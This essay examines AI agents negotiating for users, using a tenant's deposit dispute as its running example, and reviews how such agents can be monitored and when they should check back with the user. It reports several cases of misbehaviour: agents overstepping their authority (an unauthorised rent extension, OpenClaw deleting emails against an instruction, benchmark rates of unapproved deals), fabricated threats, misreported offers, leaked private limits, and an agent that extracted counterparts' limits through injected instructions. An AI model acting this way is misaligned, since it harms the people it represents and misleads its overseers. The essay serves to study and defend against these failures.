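People also tire of false alarms. Kim and colleagues cite a user study of an earlier warning tool in which 62% of users called false alarms a common problem. If every alarm in the example sent the user a question, 190 of the 225 questions would be unnecessary, and the user might stop reading them before an important one arrived.

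An alarm should therefore trigger a simple check, such as a second reading of the thread, which takes seconds and disturbs nobody. Suppose that a second reading confirms 90% of the correct alarms and clears 60% of the false ones. About 32 correct and 76 false alarms would remain, so 29% would be correct, nearly twice the original share. These figures are invented, and the gain would be smaller if the second reader made the same mistakes as the first. Giving the second reader the original emails without the agent's notes should make its errors more independent. If the second reading confirms the alarm, the agent's next step should depend on who has the missing information and how harmful a mistake would be.

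### Checking the agent's own drafts

An agent can check its own email before sending it, whereas it can't control the other person's reply. Checking a draft is also technically easier than predicting a reply, because the text already exists. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan trained the same small model to detect attacks in Wikipedia conversations and to forecast them. It detected attacks with 95.5% accuracy when it could read the whole conversation, but forecast them with only 65.4% accuracy from the civil part. The 95.5% figure won't fully carry over to agents, because their worst sentences may be perfectly polite.

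Tran and colleagues describe ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people in online discussions how likely their conversation is to derail and whether the reply they are drafting would raise or lower the tension. An agent could do the same by comparing the forecasts for the thread with and without its draft.

An agent's monitor can compare a draft with the record, and it should look for accusations that no document supports, threats that haven't appeared before and demands firmer than the user's own. This is more precise than a tension score alone, which would miss some of the most harmful drafts, such as a courteous letter that threatens court action without the user's permission.

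Suppose the agent in the deposit case drafts this: "You have ignored all our requests and are deliberately withholding the deposit. Unless the full 1,200 euros arrives by Friday, we will go to court." The clerk replied on day 40, so "ignored all our requests" is false. The lease shows that the payment is late but not that the delay is deliberate. If the tenant asked for the full sum by Friday "if possible", the agent has turned a wish into a condition. The threat of court is new, and the tenant's instructions require the agent to check back before making one. Without those sentences, the agent can still point out that the payment is ten days late and ask for a date.

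The monitor should work from the emails, the lease and the user's exact words rather than the agent's notes, which may already record the accusation as a fact.

Some checks don't require a language model. A program can record every sum, deadline and named authority in the agent's outgoing messages and flag any that change. A rule that held any message with a shorter deadline or a larger claim would have stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats to its simulated supplier early, even if whoever wrote it knew nothing about deliveries. The same rule would sometimes hold a justified demand, such as when another month's rent has fallen due, so it too should first prompt a review of the message.

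Monitoring drafts is also less reliable when the problem is rare. Pan and colleagues found invented urgency toward the counterpart in only 0.9% of runs with a user, so if a monitor wrongly flagged even 5% of sound drafts, most of its flags would be wrong. Preference hardening, at 17.4%, is common enough for a monitor to be useful. If the monitor caught 80% of hardened drafts and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, about 63% of its flags would be correct.

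## When to ask the counterpart, ask the user or wait

Suppose a second reading of the deposit case is also alarming, but the agent still can't tell whether the office is stalling. It can send a formal demand, send a friendly reply, ask somebody or wait a few days. Decision theory can help compare these options. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the agent's decision enough to justify the delay and trouble of asking. Decision theorists call that improvement the value of information.

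*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to an email assistant called LookOut. LookOut read each message that its user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. The two thresholds depended on how much harm each mistake would do. For instance, an unwanted calendar window would be more annoying to a user who was deep in other work, so LookOut should be more certain before opening one.

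### What an answer is worth

The same method works for a dispute. Let p be the probability that the hostile reading is right, which here means that the office is stalling. A is the loss if the agent sends a firm reply, such as a formal demand with a deadline, to an office that was about to pay. B is the loss if it sends a mild reply to an office that is stalling. The cost of asking, including delay and annoyance, is c. If the right reply costs nothing, the expected losses are:

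firm reply: (1 − p)A

mild reply: pB

Without more information, the agent should choose the reply with the smaller expected loss. An answer that settled the matter would remove that loss, so the agent should ask if

c < min{(1 − p)A, pB}

Suppose p is 25%, as after one curt reply in the earlier example. Suppose also that A is 200 euros, for a lawyer's review and a worse reference, and B is 80 euros, for two more weeks without the money. Both sums are invented. A firm reply then costs 150 euros on average and a mild one 20, so asking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 20 euros. If the tenant would miss a legal deadline during those two weeks, B might rise to 400 euros. A mild reply would then cost 100 euros on average, and asking would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

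| Chance that the office is stalling | Expected loss from a mild reply (B = 80) | Expected loss from a firm reply | Most that an answer is worth (B = 80) | Most that an answer is worth (B = 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 180 | 8 | 40 |
| 25% | 20 | 150 | 20 | 100 |
| 67% | 53 | 67 | 53 | 67 |
| 97% | 78 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the cost of asking is fixed, the rule produces two boundaries like LookOut's. If a question costs 10 euros and B is 80, the agent should ask when p is between 12.5% and 95%, reply mildly below that range and firmly above it.

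The rule's main weakness, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that an agent can be too sure to ask, even without good reason. An agent that is 97% sure the office is stalling calculates that an answer is worth only 6 euros. Claude 3.5 Haiku treated it as certain that a supplier had cheated it, so the rule would not have led it to ask. A developer could limit this problem by not letting tone alone raise p above, say, 90%. An agent about to send a formal demand based only on tone would then always find it worth spending up to 20 euros to ask.

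Most answers leave some doubt about whether the office is stalling, so they are worth less than the table suggests. Suppose the agent asks the clerk for a payment date, and that 90% of honest offices would give one but so would half of the stalling ones. A date lowers the probability of stalling from 25% to about 16%, and a refusal raises it to 62.5%. When B is 80, a firm reply is better only if that probability is above 71%, so the agent would reply mildly whether or not it got a date, though the tenant may still want to know the date. When B is 400, a firm reply is better above 33%, so a refusal would lead the agent to reply firmly. Asking then lowers the expected loss from 100 euros to 65, which makes the question worth 35 euros.

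An agent can apply this test without any numbers. Before asking a question, it can work out what it would do after each likely answer. If it would do the same thing in each case, it can usually skip the question.

The calculation treats the reply as final, which makes mild replies look worse than they are. An agent that writes politely on Monday can still send a formal demand on Friday, but it can't unsend a demand that the clerk has already passed to a lawyer. B is therefore often just the loss from a delay, whereas some of A may be permanent. Unless a deadline is close, this favours starting mildly.

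Waiting can also provide information, because the money may arrive. Suppose that 60% of honest offices in this position would pay within a week and that no stalling office would. If a week passes without payment, the probability of stalling rises from 25% to about 45%. That is still too low for a formal demand when B is 80, but high enough when B is 400. Another advantage of waiting is that the clerk asked for it. But an agent with a legal deadline in four days can't wait a week, and any agent that waits should set a date to review the matter.

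### Who can answer what

The clerk knows what the clerk meant, which step is outstanding and when the office expects to pay. The tenant knows whether the office phoned, whether the keys came back late and what the two sides agreed in person. Each can be a poor source on what the other knows. If the agent asks the tenant whether the office is stalling, the answer will mostly reflect the tenant's annoyance.

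| What the agent needs to know | Best source |
|---|---|
| When the deposit was due | The lease |
| Whether the office has already explained the delay | The tenant, then the clerk |
| Which step is outstanding, and the expected date | The clerk |
| Whether 1,150 euros would be enough | The tenant |
| How much the reference matters | The tenant |
| Whether to threaten court | The tenant |

Only the user can say how much conflict is acceptable, and that affects the decision even when the facts don't change. If the tenant has already found a flat and no longer needs a reference, A might fall from 200 euros to 100, and a formal demand would become the better choice at 56% rather than 71%. The agent can't learn this from the clerk's emails, but it can ask the user once, in the first briefing, and avoid several later questions.

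Authority is the one item in the table that the agent can't weigh against the drawbacks of asking. Even if the agent is 99% sure that the office is stalling, and is right, it must not threaten to go to court without the tenant's permission.

### A promise the landlord did not keep

A counterpart's answer is also less useful if whoever gave it lacked the authority to. In Raleigh, North Carolina, Laura Mack owed her landlord nearly $4,000 in rent. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the leasing office emailed to ask which date would suit her, then replied "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works". The exchange began on 8 November, an eviction notice followed on the 16th, and she lost her home on the 19th, according to *Woman Evicted After Landlord's AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay* (DRMahfouz, 2026).

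When Mack confronted the office, a leasing agent allegedly told her that Olivia, the complex's AI agent, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. The complex has not publicly confirmed this. The emails carried the apartment complex's name and gave no sign that an AI had written them. One sympathised with her about a hole in her bathroom ceiling. *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) reports that Mack was still fighting the eviction on 2 December.

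If the leasing agent's explanation is right, Olivia may have understood Mack perfectly, but it needed to ask its own user, the landlord, whether it could agree to the date. Answering might have taken a member of staff a minute, and Mack could have looked for the money or for somewhere else to live. Instead she received a clear promise and then an eviction notice, which would look like bad faith. The office could still have caught the problem before it evicted her. State senator Jim Burgin told the broadcaster WRAL that the office should have reviewed its documents first.

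Companies have handled such promises differently. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes a home warranty company that first refused to honour its chatbot's offer, then paid after a reporter contacted it. Moneywise quotes Utah's consumer protection director as saying that a company is ultimately responsible for what its representatives say, and that a robot can be a representative. It also describes a Canadian ruling that made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a refund. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. None of this decides Mack's case, which is in another jurisdiction.

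An agent acting for a tenant can't rely on the law to settle this in time. If a letting office replies "Friday works", the agent can ask whether someone at the office has approved the payment, and keep a record of the answer. The question is reasonable whether the agent is dealing with a person or an automated system, and an honest office can answer it easily.

### A check-back for the deposit case

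Before it answers the clerk's curt reply, the agent could send the tenant this:

> The letting office answered this afternoon: "As I said, this is being handled. Please stop sending these." I can't find anything they told us earlier. I can't tell from this message whether they have spoken to you by phone, are waiting for the landlord, or are putting us off. Has anyone from the office been in touch since you moved out? If not, I suggest this reply: "Thank you, and sorry for the repeated emails. Could you tell me which day to expect the deposit? I won't write again before then." If I haven't heard from you by six tomorrow evening, I'll send that reply and wait. I won't mention legal action or accept a deduction unless you tell me to.

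The tenant can see the clerk's exact words and disagree with the agent's reading of them. The question is about a fact the tenant knows, and one word can be enough to answer it. Showing the draft matters too, because a tenant who approves "a polite follow-up" hasn't approved its wording, and the agent might write a sentence the tenant would have struck out.

An agent might ask a tenant, "The office is refusing to return your deposit. Shall I send a formal demand?" A tenant who trusts the agent will say yes whether or not the office is refusing, so the answer gives the agent permission but doesn't show whether it read the office correctly.

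The tenant may not answer the agent's question. LookOut had a similar problem with busy users. It waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want its help, then apologised and disappeared. Horvitz also recommended that a program that is unsure should do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't find an exact date in an email, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing a day. In a dispute, the agent should default to an action that the user has already authorised and that leaves other choices open, such as asking the clerk for a date rather than threatening court.

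Waiting is riskier when there is a legal deadline, because the tenant may lose the claim. The agent should ask the tenant as soon as it finds the deadline and explain what they stand to lose. It could also ask during the first briefing what to do if it can't reach the tenant in time.

### How often agents exceed their authority

A well-designed check-back is useful only if the agent sends it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether agents do this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent negotiates for a simulated user over refunds, hospital bills, rent and similar matters. The user gives the agent two figures. The agent may accept any offer at least as good as the first without asking, and must never accept one worse than the second. Offers in between fall into an "ask me first" band. In the deposit case, the two figures might be 1,150 and 1,000 euros, so the agent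 would have to ask the user about an offer of 1,100.

Asking the user took only one of the agent's ten turns, and the simulated user always approved an offer that met the limit. Even so, the 17 models accepted an offer in the band without asking, or shared a document that needed consent without getting it, in 2–23% of episodes, depending on the model. A simple rule-based program never did either. It reached the right outcome without breaking any of the main duties in 92% of episodes, compared with 75% for the best model. However, the program had some inside knowledge of how the benchmark labelled documents, so its result is better evidence that such a score is possible than that it is easy to reach.

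Permissions also went out of date. In 30% of situations, the user tightened the limit on the third turn, and 13% of the agreements agents reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. An approval should therefore cover only one offer or draft. If the tenant agreed to 1,100 euros last week and has since received a repair bill for the same flat, the agent should check with the tenant again.

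Some agents asked users to approve amounts the counterpart had never offered. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, did this in 27% of episodes, while the other models did so in at most 7%. Some of these requests may have been for counter-proposals the agent wanted to make, rather than false reports of an offer. But a user who sees "Shall I accept 1,100?" will assume that the counterpart has offered that amount.

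Across all the models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu tested only models with downloadable weights, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and turned off or limited their extended reasoning. The rates may therefore be higher than those of the leading commercial agents.

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues, mostly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, tested stronger models in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked, and expanded them into 286 tasks called AuthorizationBench. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it and which actions go too far. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there from the user's account. The software doesn't block the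 forbidden action, so the agent has to hold back by itself.

Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and standing instructions). The models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The best combination did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. The tasks come from situations where agents have been prone to overstep, so these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary errands.

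Agents overstepped at about the same overall rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%), and the combinations that finished more tasks didn't overstep any less. Agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an awkward official procedure (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). One of the ordinary pressures is a conflict between a standing setting and a current instruction, which resembles the confusion over permissions in the Toronto keyboard sale.

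### Does asking keep an agent within its authority?

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject. They call it an association, and it may arise because more careful runs have both more questions and fewer violations. More questions didn't always come with fewer violations. At high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 asked before finishing in 51% of runs, compared with 40% at low effort, but it also overstepped more often (19.6% compared with 16.2%).

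Asking questions didn't always prevent violations, partly because agents often asked too late. In 313 runs the agent both asked a question and overstepped, and in 214 of them (68.4%) every question came after the first violation.

We can use the published counts to correct roughly for this by grouping the 214 runs in which the agent asked only after a violation with the runs in which it never asked. Agents overstepped in about 25% of this combined group, compared with about 5% of runs in which they asked before any violation. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of asking early, because an agent that oversteps at its first move has no chance to ask beforehand. The true effect could be small or large. An experiment that required the question in some runs and not in others would help to measure it.

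Asking the user may also work less well in practice than it did with the simulated user, which always answered, understood its own limits and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. Zhang and colleagues did not test slow replies, changing preferences or fatigue from repeated confirmations, all of which they say could alter the result.

### An instruction to wait that disappeared

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting emails.

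The real inbox was much larger. When an agent runs out of room in its working memory, it may use context compaction, which compresses earlier text into a summary. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that she told the agent to stop but couldn't make it do so from her phone, and had to run to the computer hosting it.

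When Yue later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent said it did and admitted violating it. That answer is poor evidence that the agent had the instruction in mind while it was deleting, because her question repeated the instruction and language models readily agree with what a user tells them.

A dispute that lasts for months could expose the tenant to the same risk. The instruction not to threaten court comes at the beginning, and the emails, leases and inspection reports pile up after it. The agent could summarise all this as "Tenant wants deposit back, office is late, be firm" and leave out the limit on its authority.

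A developer can keep such limits in a separate record and have an ordinary program check them before an email is sent. Liu tried something similar with one model, adding code that blocked binding steps without the required approval. The code removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did not significantly raise the model's overall success, because the model still revealed its user's secrets in messages the code didn't inspect.

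The same limitation applies to threats, because they are written in ordinary sentences. A program needs a model or a list of phrases to find them, and will miss some. It can easily block the agent from accepting a deduction if the agent has to press a particular button to accept one. The user also needs a stop control that works from a phone and cuts off the agent's access to email, instead of sending the agent another message to interpret.

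### Where check-backs fail

When an agent checks back with its user, it can pass on its own misreading or, as in some of Pan and colleagues' negotiations, a false report. Quoting the original message helps in both cases if the email program inserts the quotation, because the agent then cannot change a figure or leave out a sentence. The agent may still choose a misleading message to show. A link to the whole thread lets a suspicious user read the other messages, though few users will open it every time.

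Users may also approve without reading. If the tenant reads half of the check-backs carefully and approves the rest automatically, the value of a 20-euro answer falls to about 10 euros on average, but the delay costs as much as before. The experiment in *Is That Clear?* found that even a sensible question can make a user less wary.

Asking the user less often should help. The agent can send requests and reminders that plainly fall within its mandate without checking back, and ask only about new threats, new concessions and facts that only the user knows. When it does ask, it can put the important change first. A tenant is less likely to approve a threat by accident if the message opens with "This draft threatens court for the first time" than if the threat is in the fourth paragraph of a polished letter. For a serious step, the agent could ask the tenant to choose between two drafts, since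 choosing takes slightly more attention than saying yes.

Of the drawbacks of asking the user, benchmarks measure delay worst, because their simulated users answer at once. A real tenant may take a day, and the office may prepare its payments only on Thursdays. The agent can shorten the delay by gathering the lease and inspection photos while it waits, so it is ready to send whichever reply the tenant chooses. It can also consider when to ask. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email than with a short one, because Horvitz's measurements showed that people wanted time to read first. An agent might likewise hold a routine question until the evening but send an urgent one at once.

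### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This resembles the value-of-information test, because in both an assumption matters if changing it would change the action. In an explanation of the document, OpenAI says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An agent following this advice might choose the wording of a reminder but ask before sending a threat, which it can't take back.

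Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, which leaves the decision to pause and ask a question largely to the model. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, and keeps some for especially high-stakes behaviour. It objects that a model can apply a rule badly in a situation nobody foresaw. The constitution is more definite that Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent an appropriate person from stopping or pausing it.

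Disputes give some support to both rules and judgment. A tenant will want to know in advance that the agent will never threaten court without asking, and a rule can assure them of this better than judgment can. But nobody can list every sentence that might commit a user. The reported mistake in Raleigh was telling a tenant that a date "works", which is harmless in most emails.

Despite the difference in approach, the two models behaved similarly in AuthorizationBench. GPT-5.6 Sol asked its user a question before finishing in 43% of runs and overstepped in 15%, while Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 46% and overstepped in 18%. The test wasn't designed to compare the two documents, and the models differ in many other ways.

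Both documents are too general to determine whether an agent may tell a clerk that 1,150 euros would be acceptable, so the user or the company that sells the agent has to decide.

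## Which replies calm a dispute without giving the case away

The agent may know what "being handled" refers to and what the tenant will accept before it answers the clerk, but it still has to choose its words. A harsh reply may start the quarrel the tenant wanted to avoid, while a soft one may cost the tenant money. The evidence on both risks comes mostly from people in disputes and from AI agents haggling over prices.

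### Replies that break the pattern

Brett, Shapiro and Lytle found that negotiators tended to answer threats with threats, but could break the habit by not reciprocating. For example, if the clerk quotes a clause about late keys, the agent can ask what the office needs to close the file. Negotiators could also pair a firm point with a cooperative one, as in "The lease gave 30 days. Is there a document I can send to speed this up?" Or they could say what was happening: "We are both quoting the lease, and neither of us knows when the money will arrive."

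A reply that is both friendly and firm is probably the most useful for an agent, because it doesn't require dropping the user's claim. A purely friendly answer to a threat may suggest that the threat worked.

*Sticks and Stones* (Brett, Olekalns and colleagues, 2007) analysed the wording of 386 real disputes between eBay buyers and sellers, with similar results. Disputes were more likely to settle when someone explained what had caused the problem, and less likely when someone expressed negative emotions or gave orders. The paper explains this in terms of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A seller who writes "The courier lost it" can still be seen as honest, while a buyer who writes "Refund me now" implies that the seller needs to be told what to do. The tenant's agent can't explain the office's delay, but it can explain why it has written three times.

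Friedman, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, studied disputes in online mediation. Expressing anger lowered the chance of a settlement, partly because it drew an angry response. But when the other party was especially vulnerable, anger was associated with more settlements. A tenant waiting for money and a reference can seldom use that exception. Both studies are observational, so part of the link may be that hopeless disputes make people angry.

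*Schmooze or Lose* (Morris, Nadler and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment on negotiating by email. People who first had a short social phone call with their counterpart got on better and reached better results than those who didn't. I doubt that an agent can reproduce this by opening with "I hope you're having a lovely week", since the clerk knows how little effort that took. A friendly phone call from the tenant to the office may help more than another email from the agent.

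### The MIT negotiation competition

The largest test of tone between AI agents was a February 2025 competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments, in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and was first told to behave as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take its whole approach from the entrant's text. Differences in results therefore came mainly from the instructions.

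In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds. The two contracts covered several issues, so a landlord and a tenant could both gain by conceding what mattered less to them. Entrants competed on how much value their agent claimed, how much value it created with the other side, what impression it left and how few messages it needed. An agent that failed to reach a deal scored zero in the price negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

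To measure style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness and advocacy for one's own needs. The same instructions could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect). The scores describe what each entrant asked for, which may differ from how the agent behaved.

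Warmer agents reached more deals in all four negotiations, so they did better overall, even though they often got slightly worse terms when they did make a deal. The table shows the effect of 50 extra points of warmth, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Negotiation | Average share ending in a deal | Effect on the agent's result, counting failures | Effect within completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
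| Price of a table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 |
| Price of a chair | 68% | +$3 | No clear effect |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

In the rental contract, it was worth giving up some points per deal to complete more deals. By the published averages, a completed deal was worth roughly 2,700 points and a failure 500, so about three more deals in every hundred negotiations would make up for losing 90 points per deal.

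That calculation depends on how bad it is to reach no agreement. A tenant with a clear lease and a cheap small claims court nearby loses much less by failing to agree than an agent in the competition did, so the tenant has less need to concede.

Dominance had no clear effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four negotiations. In completed deals, an extra 50 points of dominance earned about $4 more for the chair and 28 points more in the employment contract, with no clear gain in the other two. So a lack of warmth drove counterparts away, but asking firmly did not.

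Entrants seem to have learned the opposite lesson. Among the 157 who competed in both rounds, warmth fell and dominance rose after they saw their first results.

The styles were not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained at most 1% of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations. The model is old and weak by current standards, each negotiation was separate from the others, and no agent started with a grievance.

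### The ruthless agent and the therapist

One entrant named an agent The Art of the Deal and told it to lie, attack, issue ultimatums and never show weakness. It scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it made few deals and struggled to claim any value.

In one published negotiation, an agent was selling a chair. It could sell the chair back to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one elsewhere for $120, so any price in between would have suited both. The agent opened at $150. It refused the buyer's highest offer of $125, which was more than the alternative cost. When the buyer went back to $120, the agent called the offer "laughable" and held out for $140. It had also revealed its weak position by mentioning the $40 twice. The buyer left, and the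 agent missed a sale that could have earned it $85 more than the shop would pay.

Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It was instructed to build rapport above all, agree with criticism and keep asking what the other side wanted and why. It was also instructed to open with an extreme price, never reveal its limit and use whatever it learned to get the best terms. Selling the same chair, it also opened at $150. It sympathised with the buyer's tight budget, asked about plans for the chair, came down in small steps to $126 and added a cushion. MIT Sloan lists it as effective at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression.

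Both agents demanded too much at first. The difference was that the therapist gave its counterpart a reason to write again, and each further message was another chance to find a price. (A sharper buyer would have taken the $120 chair. GPT-4o-mini was easy to charm.)

A third agent, Mr. Nice Guy, had 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. It asked $100 for the chair, thanked the buyer at every turn, and lowered its price to $90, $85 and finally $80, while the buyer stayed at $80. That price split the range between $40 and $120 evenly, so the agent didn't do badly, but the therapist got $46 more.

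The therapist was not entirely honest, since it used sympathy partly to extract information. An agent writing to the clerk can take the same approach without the manipulation by being considerate about the clerk's workload and exact about the date.

In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because someone with poor alternatives will stay and put up with rudeness. In the deposit case, this means only the office can be rude without hurting its position.

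### Can the other side exploit a courteous agent?

A landlord's office that intends to keep a tenant's deposit would benefit from dealing with a courteous agent. It could thank the agent for its patience, promise news next week, and do the same the week after. The stalling would have no consequences, because the agent had learned not to make threats. Scale makes this worse, because the same model writes for many tenants. A large landlord could find the sentence that makes the model give in and use it on all of them. On this view, any general instruction to calm disputes transfers money from people who use agents to people willing to exploit them.

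Much of the evidence supports this. In the rental negotiations, an agent that was 50 points warmer gained about 230 points, while its counterpart gained 325. Within completed deals, the counterpart gained 84 points and the warm agent lost about the same amount.

Vaccaro and colleagues also describe an agent, Inject+Voss, that exploited how readily models follow instructions. It asked its counterparts to list a first offer, a second and a "best and final" one, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. Counterparts gave away their limits this way. One buyer wrote down $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss accepted $120. The agent finished second in the competition for value claimed, but counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12% of all agents.

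Li and Shi give an example of an agent quickly giving in to ordinary pressure. A seller wants $15,000 for a car, has told the agent to keep the $12,000 minimum secret, and will walk away below $11,500. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent names $12,000. When the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500 in cash, the agent accepts and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated". Even the models that did well on Li and Shi's benchmark leaked private information in 12% of trials on the main items and 18% on a new set.

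Language models also seem to concede more readily than people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The language models made cautious, concessionary proposals that other models usually accepted. People made proposals that followed fairness norms, and these were refused more often. The statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected.

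That last result may not justify hard bargaining in a dispute like a tenant's. The games had several players and went on over time, so a refusal probably hurt the proposer much less than a counterpart's walking away hurt agents in the MIT competition, and a tenant has only one letting office to deal with. Models are not always soft, either. In *LLM Rationalis?*, four models anchored at the extremes of the possible range and adapted less than people did to which side had the stronger bargaining position.

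Users of a weak agent may never find out that it got them worse deals. In its office marketplace, Anthropic secretly gave some participants its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one market and Opus in a parallel one, and 11 of them preferred their results from the Haiku run.

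The same experiment weakens the argument for harshness, though. Telling agents to negotiate aggressively brought no significant advantage, while using a stronger model did. One participant asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In character, it wept with gratitude over a folding bike, pointed out that the bike needed work, and got the price down from $75 to $65. But the agents were trading on behalf of colleagues and had hundreds of other listings to choose from, so this doesn't show that courtesy works against a determined cheat.

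In most of these cases, the losses came from what the agent revealed or conceded, and it could have politely refused to do either. "I can't discuss the seller's minimum, but I'm happy to consider an offer" is as warm as naming the figure. I think the exploitation objection therefore applies mainly to what an agent reveals or concedes. It applies only partly to tone, because in the competition the instructions that made agents warmer also seem to have made them concede a little. A developer who asks for a friendlier agent should check whether it also reveals or concedes more.

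Li and Shi tried to make agents firmer by giving them seven written rules. Under these rules, an agent should refuse without listing what it is refusing to discuss, keep its public offers strictly better for the user than the private limit, and hold any fallback concession in reserve. The rules cut the failure rate of Qwen3-32B from 25% to 12%, but raised that of GPT-5-mini, which already refused too much, from 44% to 76%. Across all the methods they tried, fewer leaks came with more refusals of the user's own requests.

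I worry about using one of the rules in a dispute. Under it, the agent must treat the counterpart as an unverifiable stranger whose urgency and appeals to reasonableness are tactics. This is good protection against the car buyer, but an agent that applies it to "Please stop sending these" is following an instruction to assume hostile intent. A narrower rule would give the same protection by saying that nothing the counterpart writes can change the mandate, whatever their reason for writing it.

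Training an agent to be tough can also make it less honest. Li and Shi quote Anthropic's account that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

If the office keeps stalling, the agent should limit how long it stays accommodating. It can overlook any number of cold sentences, but it should count missed payment dates. When the office misses a second one, the agent should tell the tenant and provide a draft of a formal demand.

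### A neutral model that hears both sides

Each side's agent knows things it can't safely tell the other but could tell a neutral third party. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a language model in this role with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain.

Half of the pairs kept the deal they made. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they had agreed, asked each in confidence what they really wanted, and drafted a revised deal. The revision took effect only if both accepted it, so neither had to accept terms they liked less than the original.

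Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for pairs without the model, and people who had the model's help also thought the result was fairer. The model kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added terms the pairs had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Some of the extra satisfaction may come from having had an attentive interview, because the other pairs had nothing comparable. The researchers also did not measure what the new terms were worth.

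The timing explains much of the success. A buyer with a deadline hides it until the price is fixed, because the seller could charge more. After that, revealing the deadline is harmless and may help both sides plan. The tenant and the office have no such agreement yet. If the office found out that the tenant would take 1,150 euros, it could save 50 euros, so the tenant has good reason not to tell anyone. A neutral model would be easier to use once the office has agreed to pay 1,200 euros on Friday. The two sides might then tell it that the tenant badly wants a reference and the office badly wants a forwarding address.

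Yang and Nyarko cite earlier work on live disagreements, in which a model rephrased one person's messages in a heated political exchange. The other person had a better experience, and neither person changed their views. In another study, raters judged models' interventions in written dispute problems as good as or better than those of human annotators. Neither result shows whether a model could settle an argument over money between two people who no longer believe each other. A tenant in such a dispute would also want to know who was paying for the model.

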